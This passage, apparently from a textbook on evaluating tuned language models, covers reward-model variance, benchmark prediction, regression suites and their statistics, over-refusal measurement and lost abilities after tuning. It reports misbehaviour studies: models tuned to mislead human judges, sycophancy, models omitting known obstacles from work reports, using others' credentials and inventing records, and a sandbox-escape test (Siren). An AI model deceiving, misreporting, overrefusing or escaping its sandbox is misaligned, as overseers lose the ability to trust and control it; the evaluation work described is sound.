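They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, again using a reward model in place of human judgments. Five proxy reward models differed in how much of their training data came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward's values without changing their order. It was 100% accurate, but its variance was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others on a common scale. The policy trained on it improved much more slowly than policies trained on the inaccurate proxies. In the first couple of passes through the data, training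 on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the true reward.

Accuracy still mattered. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance alone and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The exact values mean little because they come from only six reward models, one of them built to break the usual pattern. Policies trained on proxies also stopped improving sooner, and longer training could make them worse. High variance speeds up training toward whatever the reward model scores highly, even if those scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

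Collecting pairs from the policy helps here too. The reward model trained only on the policy's own responses had twice the variance of the one trained on none of them. A developer can also easily measure the variance before tuning, since this requires only sampled responses, not labels.

### What benchmark scores predict

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of tuning at a larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They used 17 reward models to tune the same 8-billion-parameter policy and measured the results on nine tests of skills and knowledge, on which the policy had averaged 54.1 before tuning.

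| Reward models in RewardBench 2 | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after tuning | Best of 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Matched, but made poor on purpose | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Different base model or training prompts | 5 | 65.8–72.6 | 54.5–58.5 | 49.2–56.4 |

The nine matched reward models differed by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them differed by barely one point. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score, 55.5. The lowest-scoring reward model produced a policy that scored 60.2, while the highest-scoring one produced a policy that scored 59.8. Differences this small could easily be noise, so all nine probably worked about equally well. The benchmark was still useful for spotting very bad reward models. One that scored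 6.1, far worse than guessing, lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.6, started from a different base model than the policy did, and tuning with it left the policy at 54.5, almost where it began. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own base model rather than download the finished reward model.

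Benchmark scores were more informative for best-of-n sampling. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they picked out of 16, which makes sense because best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, and accuracy measures that ranking. A developer can therefore put a good deal of trust in accuracy when choosing a reward model to select among finished answers, but for reinforcement learning it does little more than rule out bad reward models.

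In the tuning experiments, the researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint, or version saved during training, which probably made the reward models look more alike. If one reward model had led to a steep decline late in training and another had not, the comparison would not have shown the difference.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a decline with graders that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these graders, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In the paper's example, a user's presentation has gone badly, and the grader correctly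 prefers the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on that grader is rewarded for adding bullet points, whether or not it becomes more sympathetic.

When a verdict counted as correct only if its reasons also matched the reference explanations, the correlation with the tuned policies' average results was 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, against 0.22 to 0.38 for verdicts alone. The comparison covers only a handful of graders, several trained by the same team, and their verdict accuracy varied so little that it could hardly have predicted anything. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote or compiled the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched, so the measure may partly reflect how closely a grader resembles Gemini.

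Training a 14-billion-parameter grader on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on one benchmark slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with bad reasons grew from 40% to 47%. The remedy is to reward the grader only when both its verdict and its reasons are right. The policy's average score was 61.7 with this method, compared with 59.4 when the grader was trained on verdicts alone. An ordinary reward model gives only a number, so testers can't check its reasons. Even when a grader writes out its reasons, they may not be what decided its verdict.

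### The preferences are wrong

In the experiments with a gold model, the labels are right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. People may choose a response that only appears to do what they want, and the paper's curves leave out this source of over-optimisation. No held-out set with the same kind of labels can detect it either, because a model that learns to produce responses mistaken judges prefer will do so on new prompts too.

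In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tuned models on human-style preferences, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, and the researchers already knew which answers were right. Tuning made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the tuned models' programs were wrong but passed every test the judges wrote.

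Although nobody had trained these models to deceive, the tuning rewarded answers that looked right, and those were evidently easier to produce than correct ones. The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be different in a careful evaluation of a recent model. But the same mechanism can operate with larger models and judges who have more time, provided that the judges make errors the model can learn to exploit.

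Raters may also prefer to be told they are right, even when they know all the facts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering replies about personal conflicts made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies as better and trusted the model more. In a held-out set of their preferences, the flattery would have counted as an improvement, much as it did in users' ratings of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

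Tuning on a model grader's judgments passes on the grader's preferences in the same way. The tuning that gave Qian's small model its 83% win rate also cut the median length of its essays from 237 characters to 151, about half the requested length. The tuned model scored better with the grader even though it followed the length instruction less closely. More training data shortened the essays further, and the resulting model failed a length limit that Qian had set before training. Adding a loss term that rewards a high probability for the preferred responses restored some of the lost length. The model trained with this term still won 77% of comparisons, but its essays remained well short of the requested length.

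Developers can replace mistaken labels with better ones, from experts or from a program that checks the answer. This works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong, but still takes effort. For the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took a majority vote among strong models, then checked every example by hand because automatic matching made errors with units and rounding. For factual questions, they used two model graders and discarded the roughly 30% of cases on which the two disagreed. Discarding these cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but probably removes many of the hardest questions.

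Most of what people ask an assistant has no such check. A cardiologist could correct the labels on the chest-pain question, but expert review of every prompt would be too expensive. Experts also need enough time, since a programmer with ten minutes may miss the same bug as everyone else. A practical compromise is to have experts review a small sample of held-out pairs with no time limit and count how often they overturn the ordinary labels. If they often do, the model's answers may be getting worse even as its preference accuracy rises.

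### Repeated use wears out a held-out set

Developers usually train many variants, test them all on the same held-out pairs and keep the one that scores best. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models, with the held-out score as the proxy, so part of the winner's lead is luck.

Suppose 27 variants are all equally good, with a true accuracy of 75%, and each takes a test of 1,000 pairs. The standard error is 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring variant will on average score two standard errors above its true accuracy, or nearly 78%. With 100 variants, it would score above 78%. The expected inflation from choosing among $k$ variants is at most about $\sqrt{2 \log k}$ standard errors, and the same square root of a logarithm limits the gains from optimising a reward. Variants tested on the same pairs have correlated errors, so the real inflation is usually smaller.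 But developers also use the results to decide what to train next, which fits their models to the test more than the number of variants suggests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested there before it released Llama 4. They objected that a few companies could try many variants and publish only the result they liked. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. To test how much such data helps, they trained a model on varying amounts of it. With more of the data, its win rate on a related benchmark judged by a model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

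The leaderboard's operators replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said that they invited every developer to submit models, and that a company that tested more variants than another had not been treated more favourably. They added that they published scores only for publicly released models.

The last point answers part of the criticism. A published score based only on votes cast after the selection excludes the luck that helped pick the winner, while one that includes earlier votes retains some of it. New votes don't remove the other advantage. A company that picks the best of 27 genuinely different variants, or trains on the site's data, ends up with a model that does appeal to the site's visitors. Its score then accurately measures their votes but is less informative about how the model will serve anyone else.

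The standard remedy is to keep a final set of preference pairs that nobody looks at until the team has chosen its model, and to use it once. This keeps lucky selection from inflating the final score, provided the team accepts the result. If the model fails and the team adjusts it and retests it on the same pairs, the set has become another development set, and the team needs a new final set large enough to give a clear result.

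## How is a change for the worse found between one version and the next?

Preference accuracy and win rate each summarise a model's behaviour in a single number. A developer about to replace one version with another also needs to know whether any particular behaviour has got worse, which a behavioural regression suite is designed to test.

### Building the suite

The first step is to describe the intended behaviour in writing, precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether a response meets the description. For example, a tester can check "If the symptoms could be an emergency, the response recommends prompt care within its first three sentences", but "Gives sound medical advice" is too vague.

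The developer then turns the statement into cases. Each case has a prompt, any earlier messages or standing instructions, and a condition for passing. One question about chest tightness would show little, because the model might handle that wording well and others badly. Twenty cases could vary the symptom, the user's age and how much the user plays down the problem. A few should describe an ordinary strained muscle, so a model can't pass by sending everyone to hospital.

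Each case needs a grader. A program can check anything exact, such as a word limit. Deciding whether a response recommends prompt medical care takes a person or a model grader, whose biases carry over into the test. The grader also has to stay the same between versions, because if the developer upgrades it, cases can change from pass to fail even though the model's answers are no worse.

The old version's results are the baseline, but they can be interpreted only alongside the settings that produced them. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that scores can shift with details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the options are arranged. The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also matters. For its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings in deployment, which account for most use, and capability evaluations at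 the highest. Those safety evaluations would miss a regression that appears only at high reasoning settings. Copying the baseline from an old report is also risky because developers keep updating models after launch. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI compared the new models with the latest versions of earlier ones and noted that the earlier models' scores might differ slightly from those it published at launch.

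Before seeing any results, the developer sets a tolerance, which is the largest decline it will accept. The tolerance might be zero for a few critical cases and a point or two elsewhere. Developers who choose it after seeing the results tend to set it at whatever decline the candidate showed.

Finally, the developer has to rerun the suite on every candidate, including those whose training supposedly changed nothing relevant, because nobody can predict when a training mistake will happen. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 would give detailed instructions for making explosives if a cleverly worded system prompt told them to. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out a training dataset meant to prevent such responses.

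### Three types of case

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted ideas from software testing into CheckList, a method for writing test cases systematically. Testers list what a language system should be able to handle, such as negation, and apply three types of test to each item. The researchers developed CheckList for systems with simple outputs, such as programs that label a sentence as positive or negative. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

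A minimum functionality test is a simple case with a known right answer. For example, a sentiment classifier should label "I don't love the food" as negative. The equivalent for a chat model is the man's question about chest tightness on the stairs. The model passes if its response includes advice to see a doctor soon.

In an invariance test, the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines and checked that the predicted sentiment stayed the same. If a chat model is asked about a patient's chest pain, a tester could change the patient's name, add spelling mistakes, or have him say he is sure it's only a muscle. The last change tests for sycophancy, because his confidence doesn't affect whether he has a heart problem.

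A directional test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a particular direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive. If a man who has described chest tightness adds that it now comes on at rest and spreads to his arm, the model's advice should become more urgent.

Invariance and directional tests don't need a known right answer, so a tester can produce thousands of them by editing real prompts. But a model that always gives the same bad advice passes every invariance test, so a suite needs minimum functionality tests as well.

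Chat models are harder to test this way because their answers are free text that varies from run to run. A grader can reduce each answer to a decision, such as how soon a patient should seek care on a four-point scale, and compare the decisions. The tester should also run the unedited prompt several times. If the advice changes as often between those runs as it does when the tester changes the name in the prompt, the name isn't the cause.

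### What the average hides

Suppose the old version passes 900 of a suite's 1,000 cases and the new one passes 905, an improvement of half a percentage point. Comparing the results case by case also reveals any cases that the old version passed and the new one fails.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 860 | 40 |
| Old version fails | 45 | 55 |

The new version fixed 45 cases and broke 40. Each of the 40 is a negative flip, a case that the old version passed and the new one fails. The 45 fixes don't help a user who relied on one of the behaviours that broke.

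It matters which categories the flips fall in. Suppose the suite has 20 categories of 50 cases each. Two flips in each category would suggest slight general instability. But if 15 of the 40 flips are in the category for urgent medical symptoms, and no gains there offset them, that category's pass rate has dropped by 30 points even though the overall score has gone up.

A new failure can matter more than another if the request behind it is much more common or much more dangerous. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how often such requests occur in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Weighted by frequency, its failures come to about 11 and 69 per million requests, respectively.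 The weights also need to reflect severity, because a single failure on self-harm may lead to a death. Only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks the researchers reviewed distinguish between levels of harm.

### Telling a regression from noise

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) sets out the statistics for comparisons like this one. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of

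$$\sqrt{\frac{0.900 \times 0.100}{1000} + \frac{0.905 \times 0.095}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

But both versions took the same test, and hard cases tend to be hard for both. Comparing them case by case removes this shared difficulty. Score each case +1 for a gain, −1 for a negative flip and 0 for no change. With $g$ gains and $l$ negative flips among $n$ cases, the standard error of the average is

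$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{g+l}{n} - \left(\frac{g-l}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.085 - 0.005^2}{1000}} \approx 0.9 \text{ points}$$

Comparing the two versions case by case requires no extra testing. In this example, it reduces uncertainty about as much as doubling the number of cases would, because the correlation between the versions' scores is about 0.5. Miller found correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on the questions in popular tests.

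The 95% interval for the change runs from −1.3 to +2.3 points, so the new version may be no better overall and could be more than a point worse. A developer willing to tolerate a two-point drop could accept this result, but one willing to tolerate only a one-point drop would need more cases. "No significant difference" is a poor rule for accepting a candidate, because a worse candidate is more likely to pass when the test is smaller.

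The 40 negative flips need the same scrutiny, because a model can pass a case on one run and fail it on the next. If both versions had a 90% chance of passing each case, a single run of each would produce about 90 negative flips and 90 gains, even though nothing had changed. If each version always gave the same result on the same case, all 40 flips would be real. Testers can see which situation is closer to theirs by running the old version twice and counting the flips between the two runs.

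Running each case $K$ times on both versions reduces this noise. The squared standard error becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance between cases in how much their true pass rates changed, and $W$ is the random variance in a single comparison. In the example where nothing changed, $V$ is zero and $W$ is 0.18, so ten runs cut the standard error from 1.3 points to 0.4. Repetition does nothing about $V$, which only more cases can average out. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is) just to steady the scores, because this changes the behaviour under test.

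A tester needs to run an important case about 60 times on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its pass rate from 90% to 70%. This is practical for a few dozen critical cases, but takes a lot of compute for thousands of long tasks.

Related cases cause a different problem. Reworded versions of one scenario, like preference pairs that share a prompt, aren't independent. One remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

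$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i - \bar{d})\right)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the change on case $i$, $\bar{d}$ is the average change, and $c$ indexes the groups. If the 1,000 cases were 100 scenarios in ten wordings each, and changes within a group had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow from 0.9 points to about 2.2. Miller found that on some popular tests the clustered standard error was more than three times the simple one.

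Large suites also produce false alarms. A developer who runs 300 separate tests, each with a 5% chance of reporting a decline that didn't happen, should expect 15 false reports for a model that is no worse at anything. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a result counts only if the odds of getting it by luck are below 1 in 6,000. Fifteen negative flips and no gains in one medical category would still qualify, since the odds of 15 changes all going the same way by luck are about 1 in 33,000. Five flips and no gains would not qualify, at 1 in 32, although they might well be an early sign of a real decline. It is often better to use fresh cases to retest whatever the first run flags. On average, fewer than one of the 15 false alarms would survive the retest.

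### Refusing too little and too much

Testers have to measure harmful compliance and over-refusal together, because changes that reduce one often increase the other. A model could score well by refusing everything if testers only counted refusals, or by refusing nothing if they only used harmless requests.

Artificial Analysis, a company that publishes comparisons of AI models, introduces a safety index in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index combines four public evaluations with an adversarial one of the company's own. Each model receives harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. Its score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The first edition covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is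 a matter of judgement.

A combined score makes it harder for a model to score well by refusing everything, but it can hide a regression, as any average can. Suppose refusals of harmful requests count twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A version that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 90% of harmless ones scores 90. If its successor refuses 96% and answers 78%, it also scores 90, even though it refuses more than twice as many harmless requests. A release decision therefore needs a separate tolerance for each rate. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones, which is a stronger claim than a better combined score would support.

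Both kinds of test are especially important after a late fix. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted these models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after noticing that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's rules. Such an adjustment can also make a model refuse harmless requests close to the boundary, so rerunning the jailbreak tests alone would not be enough.

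Counting refusals and answers is still crude. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* also recommends measuring both faults, but argues that on sensitive subjects the right response "is rarely a flat refusal". A good answer to a biology student might explain how a toxin acts but not how to produce it. A grader that recognises only refusal and compliance has no correct label for that answer. Anthropic therefore wants subject specialists to decide what counts as an appropriate response and measurement experts to handle the sampling and scoring.

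A hypothetical conversation illustrates Anthropic's objection to single-message tests. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is 0.1% at the first message and, if the model has not yet given one, 0.5%, 2%, 5% and 10% at the next four. The chance of at least one harmful reply in the conversation is about 17%, but a single-message test would measure only the 0.1%. If the new version raised the chance at the fifth message from 10% to 30%, that test would show no change.

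Longer conversations are harder to keep the same for both versions. A tester can send both the same five scripted user messages, but the third may make no sense after the new version's second reply. A simulated user can respond to what the model wrote, but the two versions then end up in different conversations, which weakens the paired comparison and calls for more runs.

### A current suite

OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an update to two of its models, on 7 October 2026. Its tests include:

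- disallowed content, with separate evaluations for users under 18
- jailbreaks over one and several messages, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads)
- health and mental health, including conversations with simulated users who behave adversarially
- factual errors, including cases that users had flagged
- obeying restrictions and warnings, and being honest with users about obstacles such as a broken search tool

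The suite combines fixed questions with simulated users, and several tests concern what a model does while working with tools. One of the honesty tests, which OpenAI calls "blocker deception", reappears six weeks later in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Keeping a test from one release to the next lets a developer notice a decline. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, a difference that a single average for alignment could easily have hidden.

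User-flagged cases add failures that a test writer might never think of. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) describes OpenAI's factuality evaluation, which uses real, de-identified conversations where users reported errors. GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in September, made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on this test.

Sets like this are biased in favour of the new model. Suppose the old version gets each of these questions wrong half the time. Users flag its wrong answers, so its recorded error rate on the set is 100%. If the developer ran the old version again, it would make half as many errors without any improvement. Both versions therefore have to answer the questions afresh. A set made of the old version's failures is also nearly useless for finding negative flips, which require cases that the old version passed. And users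 can only flag the errors they notice, so a wrongly reassuring answer about chest pain may never enter the set.

Tests also become too easy. The GPT-5.6 card explains that OpenAI introduced harder cases based on real conversations because models were scoring near the top on its earlier tests. The old tests can no longer measure progress, but they are still worth running because it would be easy to see if a new version lost a behaviour that every recent version gets right.

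### Turning an incident into a test

When a serious fault appears in use, a developer can add a test for it to the regression suite so that later versions have to avoid it. The test works better if it varies the details of the original conversation but keeps the conditions that led to the fault, because a model can learn to handle just that one conversation.

Anthropic's Siren, published on 24 November 2026, is an elaborate example. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that a configuration error that summer let three Claude models into the systems of three real companies during cybersecurity tests. Siren recreates the general situation by putting an AI agent in a sandbox (a closed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) with a flaw the agent can escape through.

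Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes how Anthropic built a test of whether AI agents escape their sandboxes. Each of the 26 sandboxes has a flaw that is easy to find, so that the test measures whether a model chooses to leave rather than whether it is skilled enough to. The model gets a routine system administration task, which is sometimes impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. Something useful is placed outside, such as a password or an imitation of the internet. Claude wrote messages that urge the model to search thoroughly or stress that the work is urgent, and model graders rejected any that were unrealistic or authorised an escape. Combining these elements produces more than 1,700 scenarios.

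Siren records separately whether a model looked or tried to look outside, whether it used what was there, and whether that use went beyond any reasonable reading of the task. The four most recent models looked outside in 21–32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6–1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5. A suite that recorded only one of these outcomes would give a very different impression of the new models.

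The large drop between generations can't be chance, but the differences among the newest models might be. About 65 of the 1,700 scenarios share each sandbox, so their results may be correlated. A correlation of just 0.1 within sandboxes would make the standard errors 2.7 times as large as they would be if the scenarios were independent. The gap between 0.6% and 1.6% would then be about one standard error instead of nearly three.

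Anthropic also ran what amounts to a directional test, adding a description of the sandbox and six rules to the model's instructions. According to the company's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent models then looked or went outside the sandbox about 2% of the time or less. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter of scenarios. An old version that ignores a plain rule needs a different repair from one that was never told the rule.

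Anthropic cautions that these rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in real use. It attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but can't fully explain it. The newer models also suspected more often that they were being tested, and the researchers don't know whether this made them more careful. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* reports that Siren has been one of Anthropic's evaluations since Claude Haiku 5.5. Siren will be most useful for comparing versions, provided that later models aren't trained on its scenarios or much quicker to recognise them.

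### Did GPT-4 get worse at prime numbers?

A large fall in a test score can also mislead. In the first edition of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had damaged the model.

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a model could score almost 100% by always answering "prime" and almost zero by always answering "not prime". After trying composite numbers, they concluded that the model's default answer had changed and that it had never been good at recognising primes. A safety suite that contains only harmful requests has the same defect, because a model can score well by refusing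 every request.

The authors later repeated the comparison with 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy fell from 84% for the March version to 51% for the June version. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on this set, so the June version did little better than that. The March version scored well above 50%, so it can't have relied on a default answer alone. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection explains why the first result was so extreme, but accuracy still fell on these questions with this prompt.

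The decline still doesn't prove that the model had lost an ability. It was prompted to reason step by step, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the fall to the June version's tendency to skip the reasoning and answer immediately. It might have done better with a different prompt. In the same paper, they found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written had fallen from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which could stop even correct code from running.

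Both changes were regressions for a business that sent those prompts every day or fed the code straight into another program, whatever the cause. The repair, however, depends on the cause. A changed default or format may need only a new prompt, while a lost ability needs more training. A test suite can help tell these causes apart if it includes cases with each possible answer, several wordings of the instructions, and a grader that scores content and format separately.

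### What nobody thought to write down

Regression suites mostly test for faults that somebody has already seen or imagined. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers. Another 33 search for new examples of known types of fault, and only two look for unanticipated kinds of failure. Only about a third of the benchmarks state which risks they leave out, so a reader often can't tell whether a good score covers a particular behaviour.

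In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that was too flattering. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no deployment evaluation that measured it, so no test could fail because of it. A test added afterwards can catch the same fault in the next version.

To find faults earlier, OpenAI now gives AI agents, acting as auditors, a large amount of computing power to look for ways to make a model misbehave (*How we measure alignment*). The auditors change the task, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Staff check the findings that expose a gap in the test suite and turn them into fixed tests for later versions. The suite still can't show a decline in a behaviour that its authors, the auditors and the users who report errors have all missed.

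## Has tuning cost the model any of its abilities?

Testers run ability benchmarks on the model before and after tuning to check whether it has weakened any skill. A drop in the score is hard to interpret, because a model can score worse without having lost the ability.

### Why a score falls

Training on new text adjusts the same weights that store what the model learned earlier, so it can overwrite an existing ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. When this happens, the model loses the ability and has to learn it again.

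In other cases the model still has the answer but phrases it in a way that lowers its score. One question in DROP, a reading test whose passages contain numbers, has the expected answer "25 to 44". DROP scores answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that match the expected answer with the share of the expected words that the model used. "25 to 44" scores 100, while "People aged 25 to 44 were second most numerous" is just as correct but scores 50, because only three of its nine words match.

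Most benchmarks count a refusal as a wrong answer. If a tuned model refuses a question about toxins that its predecessor answered, the score alone can't show whether the model has lost the ability to answer it.

Tuning can also make a model's answers less varied, which matters to anyone who takes several attempts at a problem. Suppose a base model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt, while the tuned model solves 50 of them every time and the other 50 never. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model solves 50 and the base model about 30. With ten attempts, the tuned model still solves 50, but the base model solves about $100 \times (1 - 0.7^{10}) \approx 97$.

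### Telling lost ability from hidden ability

To find the cause of a decline, testers compare the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the version after preference tuning. Each needs a suitable prompt. A base model only continues text, so it usually does best when the prompt includes some worked examples. A chat model is trained on conversations and can follow an instruction about the form of the answer. Testers run every version in both formats to see how much of the decline is due to format.

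Ouyang and colleagues published results like these for the largest InstructGPT model. The table gives three of their tests: SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension), DROP, and French-to-English translation. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Same, with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | No | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
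| SQuAD v2 | Yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | No | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation | No | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation | Yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the DROP score fell by almost 12 points when the prompt had no examples but held steady when it did. The model could evidently still read the passages, and the examples showed it what kind of answer to give. After reinforcement learning, the score was lower in both conditions, so a real loss of ability is more likely at that stage. This isn't certain, because the team cut off every answer at its first line break, which would have removed the answer itself if the model had learned to start with a line of introduction. The two stages also aren't exactly comparable, since reinforcement learning began from a separate fine-tuned model that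 had also trained on some pre-training text.

Testers need to count refusals separately from wrong answers and check that the program counting them works. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) describes a program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed them whenever a model used a curly apostrophe. It counted those refusals as compliance, which inflated one model's attack success rate several-fold. In a retention test, the same bug would count refusals as wrong answers and make it look as if the model had forgotten something.

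If the ability still seems to be missing, testers can briefly train a copy of the model on a few dozen examples of it, then test the copy on new ones. A quick recovery suggests that the tuned model still had the ability, unless a comparable model without it learns just as fast.

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) report something similar for refusals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave safe responses 82.8% of the time on average across three tests, but s1.1-7B, a version with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, did so only 38.3% of the time. Ten examples were enough to restore effective refusal. They could hardly have taught the model which requests are dangerous, so it had probably kept most of that knowledge.

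### The alignment tax

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) discusses the worry that making a model helpful, honest and harmless imposes a "tax" on its performance. The team tested the effect of a long prompt containing 14 sample conversations with a polite, accurate assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python, but it made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though changing the test's formatting affected scores much more. The team had not tuned these models on preferences, and they warned that stronger methods might reduce performance more.

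InstructGPT lost much more. After reinforcement learning, it scored about 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD v2 and 15 points below on translation when the prompt contained no examples. Mixing pre-training text into the tuning recovered roughly four-fifths of the first loss and two-thirds of the second, but very little of the loss on DROP. It also doubled the training time, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that it can bring back undesirable behaviour found in the pre-training text. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the KL penalty instead, even to 100 times its usual strength, failed to repair the losses and sharply reduced the reward.

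*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in the same areas. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the model's weights from before and after tuning. According to the survey, a slight loss remains even with such remedies.

The same tuning improved InstructGPT on other tasks. On a test of whether a passage supports a conclusion, with no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 56.3% and InstructGPT scored 70.4% after reinforcement learning. When pre-training text was mixed into the tuning, accuracy at choosing the most sensible continuation of a story rose from 78.1% to 80.7%.

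### Confidence and variety

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Askell and colleagues give the example of an assistant that should be correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. To measure calibration, testers sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

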